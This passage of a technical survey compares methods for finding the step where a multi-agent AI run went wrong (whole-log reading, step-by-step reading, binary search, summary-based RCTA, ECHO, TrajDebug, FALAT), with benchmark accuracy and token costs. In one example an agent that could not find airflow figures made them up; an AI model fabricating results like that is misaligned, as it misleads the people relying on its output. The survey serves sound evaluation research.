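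This calculation assumes that false flags are independent and equally likely in every run. In practice they probably cluster, because a critic that misunderstands a tool will tend to flag it repeatedly in runs that use it, but not in other runs. Clustering lowers the average chance of an early stop. If the critic wrongly flagged 4% of steps in half of the runs and none in the other half, it would stop before step 50 in 43% of runs instead of 63%.

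A critic that reads step by step could return the wrong step even if it never raised a false alarm, because it stops at the first real error, and in most benchmarks an error that the agent later repaired is not the answer. In the airline run, such a critic would stop at the poorly chosen flight search at step 9 and never reach the labelled error at step 25. Judging more carefully wouldn't help, because the critic hasn't yet seen whether the agent will repair the mistake. Step-by-step reading is therefore better suited to benchmarks that label the first mistake than to those that label the decisive one.

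### Choosing between halves

Binary search needs few calls, but one wrong choice permanently excludes the faulty step. If each choice is right with probability q, the search succeeds with probability q^k after k halvings. With 80% accuracy per choice, that is about 41% after 4 halvings, enough for a log of 16 steps, and 21% after 7, enough for 128 steps. To succeed half of the time on 128 steps, the critic would need about 91% accuracy per choice.

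By the same formula, a critic can choose the right half most of the time and still rarely find the step with the error. Runs in LongRCA Bench usually need about eight halvings, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 15.5% on LongRCA-Mini would correspond to roughly 79% accuracy per choice, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 3.4% on the full benchmark to roughly 66%.

These figures again assume independent choices of equal accuracy. If some runs are easy throughout and others hard throughout, binary search does better than the formula predicts. With 95% accuracy per choice on half of the runs and 65% on the rest, it would succeed on 37% of 128-step logs rather than the predicted 21%. A critic biased toward one half would do much worse, because the bias would affect every choice.

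Halving is less reliable on a log than on a sorted list, where comparing the target with the middle item shows which half it is in. To choose the right half of a log, the critic needs evidence from both, because an error in the earlier half may have been repaired later, and an error in the later half is decisive only if no lasting error came before it. The critic can check both in the first call if it sees the whole range, but after each choice it no longer sees the discarded half, which may contain evidence it needs for the next one.

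In the travel-planning run with the mispriced lodging, a critic that chose correctly every time would see steps 0–222, then 0–111, 56–111, 56–83, 70–83, 70–76, 70–73 and 72–73. After the first call, it would no longer see the final itinerary at step 220. From the sixth call on, it wouldn't see the recommendation at step 83 either, so it couldn't tell which of the five properties the agent chose. In the pseudocode version, it would never see the itinerary.

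### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the original tests with GPT-4o, step-by-step reading was the most accurate at finding the exact step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues concluded that a narrow view helps a model pinpoint the step, while a wide view helps it identify the responsible agent. Two teams have since run all three procedures on much longer logs, with conflicting results. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran them when introducing LongRCA Bench, and Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) ran them in *CoLFA* to compare with their own method. The table shows exact step accuracy. Luo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested every other model except GPT-4o.

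| Model | Runs | Whole log | Step by step | By halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Who&When, short logs | 13.0% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | Who&When, long logs | 4.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Who&When, all | 17.4% | 28.8% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Who&When, all | 9.8% | 30.4% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LongRCA Bench | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | LongRCA Bench | 1.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
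| GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA Bench | 1.1% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LongRCA-Mini | 17.0% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LongRCA-Mini | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | LongRCA-Mini | 11.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LongRCA-Mini | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | LongRCA-Mini | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

No ranking of the three methods by exact-step accuracy holds across models. Step-by-step reading ranked first in every test that Luo and colleagues ran and in none that Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran, so the order seems to depend at least as much on how a team implements the methods as on the model. Many of the gaps are also small. GPT-4o's original ranking on 58 long logs is based on two or three correct answers with whole-log reading, four with binary search and four or five with step-by-step reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on 8 more runs out of 200 with whole-log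 reading than with step-by-step reading.

Results on five test sets in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also show that the ranking of the methods is unstable. On one test set, binary search came last with GPT-4o, at 9.7%, and first with Qwen3.5-9B, at 59.9%. On the long Who&When logs, GPT-4o's step-by-step score was 13.8%, with a spread of 5.6 points between repeated runs.

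The ranking for naming the responsible agent does hold up. Whole-log reading was right most often in all twelve comparisons in the table, though sometimes by a narrow margin. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was right in 53.0% of runs, against 51.5% for binary search and 49.0% for step-by-step reading. The pattern doesn't extend to the small open models that Zheng and colleagues tested on Who&When, where step-by-step reading named the agent more often than whole-log reading in 7 of 14 comparisons and less often in 4. The lead is also of limited use to a developer, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the right agent 26.2% of the time on the full LongRCA Bench, while always naming each source's most common responsible agent would be right 40.3% of the time.

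Reading the whole log may also help a critic explain the error. *TrajAudit* reports that, on the 102 coding runs of RootSE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the critic's reason correct in 42.4% of cases with whole-log reading and 14.7% with step-by-step reading. Binary search has no comparable figure because it doesn't produce reasons.

### Why the reruns disagree

Some of the lowest scores probably reflect faults in the setup more than the difficulty of the task. With binary search, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found none of the 1,140 errors in LongRCA Bench, where random guesses would have found at least nine on average. Its answers were off by an average of 77.8 steps. The labelled errors lie, on average, about 78 steps from both the start and the end of the run, so a critic that always named the first step or the last would be off by almost exactly that much. The model therefore probably chose the same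 half nearly every time.

The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash also seems to have favoured the earlier half, though less strongly. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' travel-planning runs, its binary search found 4.4% of the errors with at least 88 steps after them, but none of the 227 errors within 16 steps of the end.

A critic that reads the whole log at once may find the right passage but give the wrong step number. On the long Who&When logs, counting answers up to three steps off as correct raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 4.4% to 30.2% when it read the whole log, but only from 7.9% to 18.1% when it read step by step. The larger gain could also mean that the whole-log critic has only a rough idea of where the error is.

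The prompt matters even more. As a control for their own method, Luo and colleagues gave the critic the full text of every agent decision in one call, with new instructions to distinguish the introduction of an error from its later spread and to disregard errors that the agents had corrected. On LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 17.9% this way, against 1.4% with the standard whole-log procedure, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 19.3%, against 1.1%. Both models did better than with any of the three standard procedures.

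Luo and colleagues changed several things at once, including limiting the answer to steps where an agent made a decision, so it is unclear which change helped most. They also did not report results for step-by-step reading with the new instructions. Still, the improvement is more than twice the largest gap between the three procedures on LongRCA Bench, so a poor score for whole-log reading on that benchmark is weak evidence that models need to read the log in pieces.

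### Tokens per run and per correct answer

Zhang, Yin and colleagues give formulas for the number of input tokens. Let C be the length of the task and instructions, T the average length of a step, and i the step at which step-by-step reading stops:

- Whole log: C + nT
- Step by step: iC + T × i(i + 1)/2
- Binary search: about C log₂ n + 2nT

Binary search uses roughly twice as many tokens as one full reading because each range it reads is half the length of the last. The token count for step-by-step reading grows with the square of the number of steps read, since every call repeats all the earlier steps. For a log of 128 steps with 300 tokens each, leaving out the instructions, whole-log reading takes 38,400 tokens and binary search takes 76,200. Step-by-step reading takes 382,500 if it stops at step 50 and about 2.5 million if it never flags anything.

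Measured costs follow this pattern on long runs:

| Runs | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 5,833 | 6,533 | 5,226 |
| Who&When, long logs | 17,106 | 87,720 | 34,659 |
| RootSE | – | 306,000 | 169,000 |
| LongRCA Bench, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52,300 | 367,800 | 114,700 |
| LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52,800 | 950,000 | 130,400 |

According to figures from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the choice of procedure hardly affects the cost on logs of ten steps or fewer. On LongRCA Bench, step-by-step reading used 7 times as many tokens as whole-log reading with GLM-5.3-Flash and 18 times as many with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The ratio was probably higher for the DeepSeek model partly because it read further before flagging a step. Most of the tokens used in step-by-step reading are repeated text, so the price difference would be smaller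 with a provider that charges less for repeated input.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the model reads the whole log to identify the agent at fault, then checks only that agent's steps one by one. The hybrid found the right step in 12.3% of the long Who&When logs, more than any single procedure, but used 149,177 tokens per log.

Tokens per correct answer reflects both accuracy and token use. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on LongRCA Bench, step-by-step reading used about 12.4 million tokens for each error it located, standard whole-log reading about 3.8 million, and whole-log reading with Luo and colleagues' instructions about 290,000.

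## Summaries and chunks

Whole-log reading, step-by-step reading and binary search all give the critic the agent's original text. A program can instead shrink the record first by deleting text, having a model judge each piece separately, summarizing blocks of steps, or keeping nearby steps in full and shortening distant ones. All four methods reduce the text in each call, but they can also remove the evidence the critic needs.

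### Cutting text out

The simplest way to shorten a record is to delete part of it. Deleting the middle often removes the error, although it keeps the task at the start and the failure at the end. Going by the averages that Zhang and colleagues publish for the coding runs of LongRCA Bench, the labelled error comes about 71 steps after the start and 215 steps before the end. A program that kept only the first and last 30 steps would probably delete many of these errors.

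Some records are so long that a developer has to shorten or split them. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave whole records from TRAIL to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the model, 6% to 9% of the web research records and 23% to 29% of the code repair records didn't fit in the context window.

Qi and colleagues replaced TrajDebug's compression stage with the truncation they use when prompting a model directly. Accuracy fell from 52.8% to 20.0% on the customer service runs and from 24.4% to 15.1% on the coding runs.

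Truncation alone doesn't explain these drops. The same model, given the truncated text without any of TrajDebug's stages, scored 42.8% on the customer service runs and 17.4% on the coding runs. The likely reason is that TrajDebug discards a suspected error unless it can quote both the wrong statement and the text it contradicts. If truncation removes either passage, TrajDebug discards the error, while a model prompted directly can still make an informed guess. The experiment is good evidence that a strict method needs careful compression, but it doesn't measure how much truncation harms a simple critic.

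### Judging each span separately

A program can also keep all the text but split it into pieces and ask a model about each in a separate call. Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks divide a record into spans, such as single model calls and tool calls. For a model call, a judge model scores from 1 to 5 how well the output followed instructions and how sound the reasoning was. For a tool call, it scores whether the call achieved its purpose. A span fails if a score is below a threshold. Further questions cover an agent's work as a whole, such as whether it followed its plan or kept repeating useless calls.

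The next table gives their main localization results on TRAIL. AgentCompass is an earlier system that diagnoses runs in several stages.

| Method | Web research | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| Span framework, using GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 86.0% |
| AgentCompass | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole record | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole record | 33.6% | 0.0% |

On code repair, the framework's score is 3.4 times that of AgentCompass, though Madvil and colleagues report the ratio as 3.5. GPT-5.4 scores 12 times higher inside the framework than when it reads the whole record. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's ability.

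These percentages measure the share of flagged spans that match a labelled error, so they are a form of precision. They don't show how many errors the framework missed. TRAIL's records contain 5.7 errors on average, and a judge that flagged only the most obvious one in each record could score 100% while missing the rest. The scores also don't show whether the framework can identify the one error that caused a failure, because it returns a list of faults.

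Part of the gap may come from mistakes in copying identifiers. TRAIL identifies spans by strings such as 4ac43ea0e721bb47. A model that reads the whole record has to copy the right string into its answer, while a program that judges one span at a time already has it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched no labelled spans in the code repair records, yet its F1 score for naming error categories there was 41.0%. It may have recognized some of the errors but reported the wrong identifiers.

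The code repair scores are also based on few records. The shares of records that didn't fit in the context windows are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests there are only 31 records. The models that read whole records were scored without the longest ones, which if anything raised their scores.

The framework needs both kinds of question because a judge that sees a single span may not notice that an answer has no basis. In one run, an agent couldn't find the airflow figures it needed for two products in a video, so it made them up. The judge of the final model call gave that call a low score of 2 but wrote that the answer "correctly represents" the figures. A judge that considered the agent's work as a whole called the answer fabricated. According to a summary table in the paper, the span-level judge noticed the fabrication, but the detailed record of its comments contains no such remark.

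A judge needs to see the evidence that an error contradicts, and in TrajErrBench that evidence was almost never in the same step as the error. The framework helps by showing the judge each span's input as well as its output, and it can add neighbouring spans. It would still struggle when the evidence is in a tool output from much earlier in the run.

The labels also add uncertainty. In one TRAIL record, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators marked the tool's span as the error in two steps and the model's span in the next two. Madvil and colleagues report this as one of several inconsistencies. If a judge flagged both spans in all four steps, half of its flags would match the labels, even though it had found the fault in every step.

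### How RCTA uses summaries to find original steps

Zhang and colleagues' RCTA uses summaries to choose which original steps the critic reads. It works without any training, in seven stages:

1. **Divide the record.** A program groups consecutive steps into segments of up to 32,000 characters and 80 steps. A single step that is longer than the character limit stays whole.
2. **Add overlap.** Each segment after the first also includes up to five steps from the end of the one before, as context.
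3. **Summarize.** A model reads each segment with the task. It describes the segment's purpose and lists steps that may be connected with the failure.
4. **Make an outline.** One call groups neighbouring summaries into phases that serve the same subgoal.
5. **Retrieve candidates.** A program collects the listed step numbers and fetches the original text of up to 80 steps.
6. **Attach handoffs.** For a candidate step by an agent that carries out or checks work, the program adds the latest earlier instruction addressed to that agent. For other candidates, it adds the latest earlier handoff of any kind.
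7. **Judge.** One last call receives the outline, the summaries, the candidates and the handoffs. It decides whether the error was already in an instruction or arose when an agent carried it out, and returns the responsible role and the step.

The program divides the record at natural breaks where possible. Once a segment has at least 10,000 characters, the program can end it early when one agent hands work to another or when a checker's verdict changes from pass to fail. After the last call, it checks that the role and step in the answer exist in the record and that any quoted handoff is genuine. If a check fails, it requests a new answer once. These checks catch invalid answers but can't establish that the chosen step caused the failure.

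If the summaries list more than 80 steps, the program prioritizes possible symptoms of the failure over possible causes. This could drop the step the critic is meant to find, although the last call may still trace the error back from a symptom through an attached handoff.

The number of calls depends mainly on the amount of text. A run of 450,000 characters, about the average for the coding runs, needs at least 15 segments, because 14 segments of 32,000 characters hold only 448,000. The outline and the final judgement bring the total to at least 17 calls. If the segments averaged 24,000 characters, the run would need 19 segments and 21 calls. Each summary depends only on the original text, so a developer could run the summary calls in parallel.

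The amount of reading is modest, at roughly 170,000 tokens, or 1.5 times one full reading of the run. At four characters per token, one pass takes about 112,500 tokens. Based on the coding runs' average of 287 steps, 15 segments with full overlap would add about 27,000 tokens, and 80 candidates of average length another 31,000. The total excludes instructions, summaries, handoffs and the models' own output. Zhang and colleagues caution that they didn't compare the methods at equal cost.

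With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA identified the exact step in 24.1% of all 1,140 runs, compared with 13.2% for ECHO, the best of the five other methods. RCTA identified the responsible role in 51.1%, about 11 points more than always choosing each source's most common role. Its lead over ECHO on exact steps also held with stronger models. On the 200 runs of LongRCA-Mini, the lead was between 10 and 14 points with four of the five models tested, and each 95% confidence interval excluded zero. With the fifth, the small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the lead was 3.5 points.

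With each of those four models, RCTA located between 23 and 35 errors that all the other methods missed, but missed between 27 and 40 that at least one of them found. Running several methods would help a developer who could tell which answer to trust, but there is no obvious way to tell without the labels.

RCTA's advantage over reading the whole record may also depend on the quality of the whole-log prompt. Luo and colleagues' single call with better instructions came within about five points of RCTA on the same benchmark, but the two used different models. The gap could be considerably different if both used the same model.

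### What each part of RCTA contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts matter by removing them one at a time on LongRCA-Mini, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The p-values are corrected for testing four changes.

| Version | Exact step | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28.0% | – |
| Evenly spaced excerpts in place of retrieved candidates | 22.0% | 0.17 |
| No attached handoffs | 24.5% | 0.75 |
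| No instructions for tracing errors back | 25.0% | 0.75 |
| No checks on the output | 26.5% | 0.75 |

Every removal lowered the score, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correction. With 200 runs, the test could reliably detect only effects of nine or ten points. Each part may therefore help by a few points, or some may do nothing.

The most informative comparison replaces the retrieved candidates with the same number of evenly spaced steps, and also hides information about where the excerpts came from. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often the labelled step survived to each stage:

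| Stage | Retrieved candidates | Evenly spaced excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Among the candidates | 51.0% | 19.5% |
| Among the candidates and attached handoffs | 63.0% | 37.5% |
| In the evidence for the final answer | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| Named as the answer | 28.0% | 22.0% |

The chance that evenly spaced excerpts include a given step is about equal to the share of the run they cover, so the 19.5% suggests that the candidates make up about a fifth of a typical run. The summaries clearly help choose that fifth, since the steps they point to include the labelled one 2.6 times as often as evenly spaced excerpts do. Yet the 31.5-point advantage at the first stage shrinks to 6 points in the final answers, so the model often fails to choose the right step even when it is among the candidates.

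The version with evenly spaced excerpts also does surprisingly well compared with ECHO, which scored 13.0% on the same 200 runs with the same model, and whole-log reading, which scored 7.5%. So more than half of RCTA's lead over those methods seems not to depend on retrieving the right steps. It may come from giving the model less text or from the detailed rules in the final prompt. The settings for these tests differed from those of the main comparison, but the complete method scored almost the same under both (28.0% and 27.0%).

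Attached handoffs help in a narrower set of runs, those where the labelled error is itself a handoff. Of the 200 runs, 80 contain logged handoffs, and 41 of those have such an error. RCTA located 21 of the 41 errors, but only 10 without the attachments and 13 without the instructions for tracing errors back. In the other 39 runs, each of the three versions located 11 errors. The groups are small and Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, but a fall from 21 to 10 is unlikely to be due to chance.

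This probably explains why RCTA did best on the coding runs. In 25 of the 40 coding runs in the sample, the labelled error was a handoff, and a run contains far fewer handoffs than steps. Many developers couldn't expect the same benefit, because their agents work alone or don't log their instructions to each other. The travel, website and service runs had no logged handoffs either.

The benefit of retrieval also varies between attempts. On the 30 runs that Zhang and colleagues repeated three times, it was 0 points in one attempt and 13.3 in each of the others.

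Two attempts can agree and still be wrong. Any two attempts named the same step in at least half of these runs, but only one attempt was right in more than 30% of them, so any two could both be right in at most 30%. They therefore named the same wrong step in at least 20% of the runs, and a developer who ran RCTA twice and trusted every repeated answer would often be misled.

### Keeping several levels of detail

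A segment summary shortens every step in a block. ECHO and TrajDebug instead prepare versions of steps at different lengths and show the critic more detail for steps near the one under review. The table compares the two methods by distance in steps. ECHO includes steps before and after the one under review, while TrajDebug includes only earlier steps when it searches for errors.

| Distance from the step under review | ECHO | TrajDebug |
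|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Full text | Up to 3,000 characters |
| 2 | Key decision, up to 50 words | Up to 3,000 characters |
| 3 | Key decision, up to 50 words | Up to 1,200 characters |
| 4 to 5 | Summary, up to 20 words | Up to 1,200 characters |
| 6 | Summary, up to 20 words | Up to 600 characters |
| 7 or more | Milestone, up to 15 words | Up to 600 characters |

The TrajDebug column follows the paper's appendix. The main text describes a stricter rule, under which only the current step and the task instructions appear in their most detailed version.

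*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) introduces ECHO for the Who&When logs. ECHO shortens each step without a language model, by searching for phrases such as "I conclude" or "therefore" and copying what follows. If it finds none, it takes the beginning of the step. Three copies of one model then examine the shortened record, each with different instructions, such as to demand strong evidence or to question assumptions. A vote weighted by their stated confidence decides the answer.

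Searching for phrases takes little computation, but it is crude. ECHO's published code keeps only the first match in a step and stops copying at the first full stop, even one inside a number or a file name, so "Therefore the total is $172.50" becomes "the total is $172." The search for "so" also matches the end of "also", so the program can record a passing remark as a conclusion. If an agent explains its decisions in words the search doesn't cover, or acts without explaining them, the search will extract little for the analysts to read.

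The layers also affect long logs far more than short ones. The median log in Who&When has 10 steps, most of which are within six of any given step. In a log of 287 steps, at most 13 are that close, so the analysts would see at least 95% of the log as milestones of 15 words or fewer. Who&When is therefore a weak test of how well ECHO's milestones preserve evidence, even though ECHO did well on it. On the coding runs in LongRCA Bench, ECHO located 7.8% of the errors.

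Even on Who&When, the layers seem to have helped little in finding the exact step. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced a view of only the neighbouring steps with the four layers, step accuracy rose from 15.1% to 17.0% on the hand-designed teams' logs and from 15.7% to 19.2% on the others, but neither gain was significant. The layers helped more in naming the responsible agent, where accuracy on the hand-designed teams' logs rose from 28.6% to 44.7%. Replacing the original step-by-step analysis with the voting panel raised step accuracy more, to 23.2% and 46.1% respectively.

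Using a language model to extract the key content might work better. Step accuracy on the hand-designed teams' logs rose from 28.1% to 43.8%, but token use tripled from about 54,000 to 166,000. Banerjee and colleagues tested this version only on a sample of shorter logs. Both of its published scores, 43.8% for steps and 75.0% for agents, are multiples of 1/16, so the sample may have been as small as 16 logs. They don't give the phrase-matching version's score on the same sample, so the improvement could reflect easier logs.

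TrajDebug uses a language model to write three versions of each step. The prompt requires the model to keep names, identifiers, numbers with their units, dates, file paths and error messages exactly as they were, and to include constraints and plans in all three versions. If a version is too long, the model should cut the surrounding prose first.

Rules like these could have preserved the evidence in the travel-planning run with the mispriced lodging. TrajDebug's rules would keep the words "for 2 nights" in the agent's note of "$317 for 2 nights". A looser summary might shorten the note to "$317", which would match the search result and hide the fact that the agent added "for 2 nights". But the search result listed prices for several properties, and a 600-character version might not have room for them all.

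When the model chooses the decisive error at the end of the process, it sees every step of the run in the most detailed version available, but the program still cuts each one off at 800 characters. A 3,000-character version therefore loses nearly three quarters of its text, including anything important near the end. The 600-character version would have fitted without a cut.

Writing a separate set of summaries for every step also takes many calls. On a run of 287 steps, TrajDebug would need 287 calls for compression and up to 287 more to look for errors, before classifying or comparing the errors it found. RCTA can finish with 17 calls. But TrajDebug checks each step individually, so it is less likely to overlook a step because its neighbours seemed more important.

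### What a summary loses

A summarizer has to select details before anyone knows which ones matter. In RCTA, it receives the task, one segment and a few earlier steps, but not the rest of the run. In the travel-planning example, the segment with the lodging search would contain a list of prices and five tidy notes, but nothing to show that the plan later went over budget. The summarizer could list step 73 as suspicious only if it detected the unsupported unit without that information.

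Finding an error may also require two or more details from different segments. If each summary independently had an 80% chance of keeping the relevant detail from its segment, the summaries would keep both of two details 64% of the time and all of three details 51% of the time. RCTA reduces this risk by returning to the original text, but it can retrieve a step only if a summary lists it or a handoff rule adds it.

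RCTA's summaries listed the labelled step in 102 of the 200 runs on LongRCA-Mini. Attaching handoffs, which requires no judgement about what is suspicious, added it in another 24. In the remaining 74 runs, the final call never received the step's original text. The final answer was right in 56 runs, so in about 70 others the final call had the text but still missed the error. On this estimate, the choice of what to show the critic causes about as many wrong answers as the critic's own judgement.

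The split is approximate, because in the last call the model can name a step that appears there only in a summary. A summary also did not necessarily lose information in every one of the 74 runs. In some, the model may have read the faulty step in full and wrongly judged it correct, and in others the label may be questionable.

The cleanest way to measure summary loss would be to have the same critic, with the same instructions, judge records short enough to fit in one prompt, once in full and once as summaries. Researchers would then count the errors it found only in the full text. They could also check whether the passages that annotators cited as evidence survive in the summaries, which would separate lost evidence from poor judgement. The experiments on RCTA, ECHO and TrajDebug compare one way of shortening with another, or change the prompts and the number of calls along with the text,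 and none of them includes either test.

LongRCA Bench may slightly favour methods that use summaries. Its annotators navigated the records using summaries written by a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, so they may have looked more closely at steps that the summaries mentioned. RCTA's main results use the same model family, whose summaries may highlight the same steps. RCTA also leads when it uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which suggests that this overlap isn't the main reason for its success, though different models may also tend to leave out the same kinds of detail.

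## Tracing an error back to its source

A wrong step contradicts something, usually an earlier part of the record, and later steps may build on the error, repair it or ignore it. Several methods use a model to trace these links and choose the step where the damaging error began. TrajDebug follows each error through the run, FALAT and CHIEF map how steps depend on one another, AgentRx checks steps against explicit rules, and SAFARI gives the critic tools to search the record. All of them infer the cause from the text of a failed run. Testing the cause directly requires replay, which means changing the step and running the task again.

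### How TrajDebug follows an error

TrajDebug first examines each step together with a compressed version of the steps before it. Qi and colleagues call a suspected error a trigger and write it as

e = (t, c, p, q_w, q_r)

where t is the step, c is the kind of source the error contradicts, p is the activity in which it appears (such as planning or verification), q_w is the wrong statement and q_r is the text it contradicts. The model must quote both passages word for word, or TrajDebug discards the trigger. The contradicted text may come from the task, an earlier step, the environment's feedback or the same step.

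The quotations give a developer something to check. They also seem to improve accuracy. When Qi and colleagues removed this part of the method, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 46.3% on the customer service runs and from 24.4% to 20.9% on the coding runs. But the rule excludes errors that contradict nothing in the record. Applied strictly, it would make TrajDebug discard the lodging error in the travel-planning run, because the per-night pricing rule was not in the log.

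The second stage groups triggers that contradict the same thing. In the airline run, the agent offered the forbidden upgrade at step 25 and tried to book it at steps 27 and 31. All three steps break the same-cabin rule, so TrajDebug treats them as one error that began at step 25. Grouping reduced 15 triggers to nine errors. If an agent repairs an error and later repeats it, TrajDebug counts two errors.

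TrajDebug also checks whether the agent could have known it was wrong. A reasonable early guess doesn't count as an error until the evidence against it is visible. If the agent still relies on the guess after that, TrajDebug moves the start of the error to that later step. This fits Traverse's definition of an error but not LongRCA's, so it could lower TrajDebug's score on LongRCA Bench.

A model then classifies each error by whether the agent resolved it and whether it had a lasting effect:

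| State | Resolved | Lasting effect | Example | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean resolution | Yes | No | Step 9: a search ignored the customer's preferred times, but the next turn found a suitable flight | No |
| Costly resolution | Yes | Yes | Step 13: cost estimates left out a $30 insurance fee | Yes |
| Manifest active | No | Yes | Step 25: the agent offered an upgrade that the policy forbids | Yes |
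| Latent active | No | No | An agent miscounts search results, but nothing uses the count | No |

An error has a lasting effect if it caused an irreversible change, such as a submitted order, or if later steps or the final result still reflect it. A repaired error also counts as lasting if the repair came more than half the run's length after the error. This last test ignores how much effort the agent spent on the error, so a harmless slip corrected late would pass. An error in the second half of a run can never pass this test.

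Four errors in the airline run remained for the final judgement, beginning at step 13 (the missing fee), step 25 (the forbidden upgrade), step 33 (splitting a payment in a way the booking system doesn't support) and step 39 (retrying a gift card that had already failed). Correcting the fee would not have changed the agent's impossible plan, and the payment errors occurred only because the agent was trying to carry it out. TrajDebug therefore chose step 25, as the annotators had.

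The prompt for this judgement also tells the model that steps 1 to 3 are often normal exploration and shouldn't be chosen unless they clearly introduce the root cause. This instruction suits TrajErrBench, where decisive errors tend to come later, but it could lower accuracy on tasks such as GAIA, where agents often go wrong at the first step.

### TrajDebug's scores and costs

Qi and colleagues ran TrajDebug with Qwen3-235B. The table compares TrajDebug's exact step accuracy with that of Qwen3-235B prompted directly and with that of the best of seven models prompted directly.

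| Runs | TrajDebug | Same model, direct prompt | Best direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GAIA (research questions) | 38.8% | 33.3% | 34.7% (two models) |
| WebShop (shopping) | 26.0% | 18.0% | 32.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Who&When, long logs | 22.4% | 17.2% | 27.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Who&When, short logs | 48.4% | 42.1% | 46.8% (two models) |
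| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 52.8% | 42.8% | 52.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 24.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% (three models) |
| Average of the seven sets | 34.1% | 25.7% | 31.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

TrajDebug clearly does better than its own model alone, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model prompted directly, is small. The average gives every set equal weight, although the sets range from 49 to 400 runs. When every run has equal weight, TrajDebug found about 42% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 40%, a difference of about 18 runs out of 869. On the customer service runs, the difference was one run.

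A direct prompt did better than TrajDebug on two sets. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro located three more errors in the 50 shopping runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 located three more in the 58 long Who&When logs. Both differences could be due to chance, as could TrajDebug's lead on the coding runs, where it located 21 errors out of 86 and the best direct prompts located 15. TrajDebug also had an advantage in the coding comparison because the direct prompts used truncated records.

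TrajDebug uses about 1.4 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as a direct prompt. To separate the method's effect from that of the extra computation, Qi and colleagues asked the same model directly 40 times for each run and took the most common answer. This raised its average accuracy from 25.7% to 29.6%, a gain nearly half as large as TrajDebug's. The rest of TrajDebug's gain may come from its stages or its fuller view of the record.

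The labelled error reached the final list of candidates in only 42% of the runs. TrajDebug named the error 45.5% of the time when it was on the list and 39.1% of the time when it wasn't, because the final model can choose a step that isn't listed. The paper describes strict conditions for doing so, but the published prompt calls the candidates "hints" and lets the model choose any other step. Of TrajDebug's 363 correct answers, 197 were steps that its earlier stages had missed or discarded.

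The final list still seems to produce most of the improvement. In runs where the list contained the labelled step, TrajDebug gave 58 more correct answers than the same model did when prompted directly, compared with 20 more in the other runs. In 42% of the runs that TrajDebug got wrong, it never detected the labelled error. In 18% it detected the error but discarded it, and in 40% it kept the error on the final list but chose another step. Better detection and better final judgement would therefore help about equally.

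### Dependency graphs, rules and active search

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels the links between suspicious steps. Before reading the intermediate steps, a model sees only the wrong final answer from the run and writes down what the task requires, what each agent should do and what is likely to go wrong. The method starts this way because an agent's later steps can be consistent with its first mistake, so a critic that checks only for consistency may accept them all.

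FALAT then divides the record into blocks, summarizes each at two levels and picks out suspicious steps. For each pair of these, a model chooses one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The later step builds on the earlier one | If the earlier step was wrong, it takes the blame |
| Error shift | The later step adds a new error or changes an old one | The later step stays a suspect |
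| Correction | The later step repairs the earlier one | The earlier step is cleared if its effects end there |
| Dead end | Nothing uses the earlier step's result | The earlier step is usually cleared |
| Redundancy | The later step repeats known information | The repetition is usually cleared |
| No influence | The later step doesn't depend on the earlier one | Blame doesn't pass between them |

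FALAT keeps up to three suspected steps and asks a model whether correcting each one would have produced the right answer. It chooses the earliest step that passes this test, then compares it with the two steps on either side.

In the travel-planning run, these rules would probably lead to step 74, because the recommendation at step 83 and the budget at step 86 follow up on it. The labelled step is 73, which no later step seems to follow up on.

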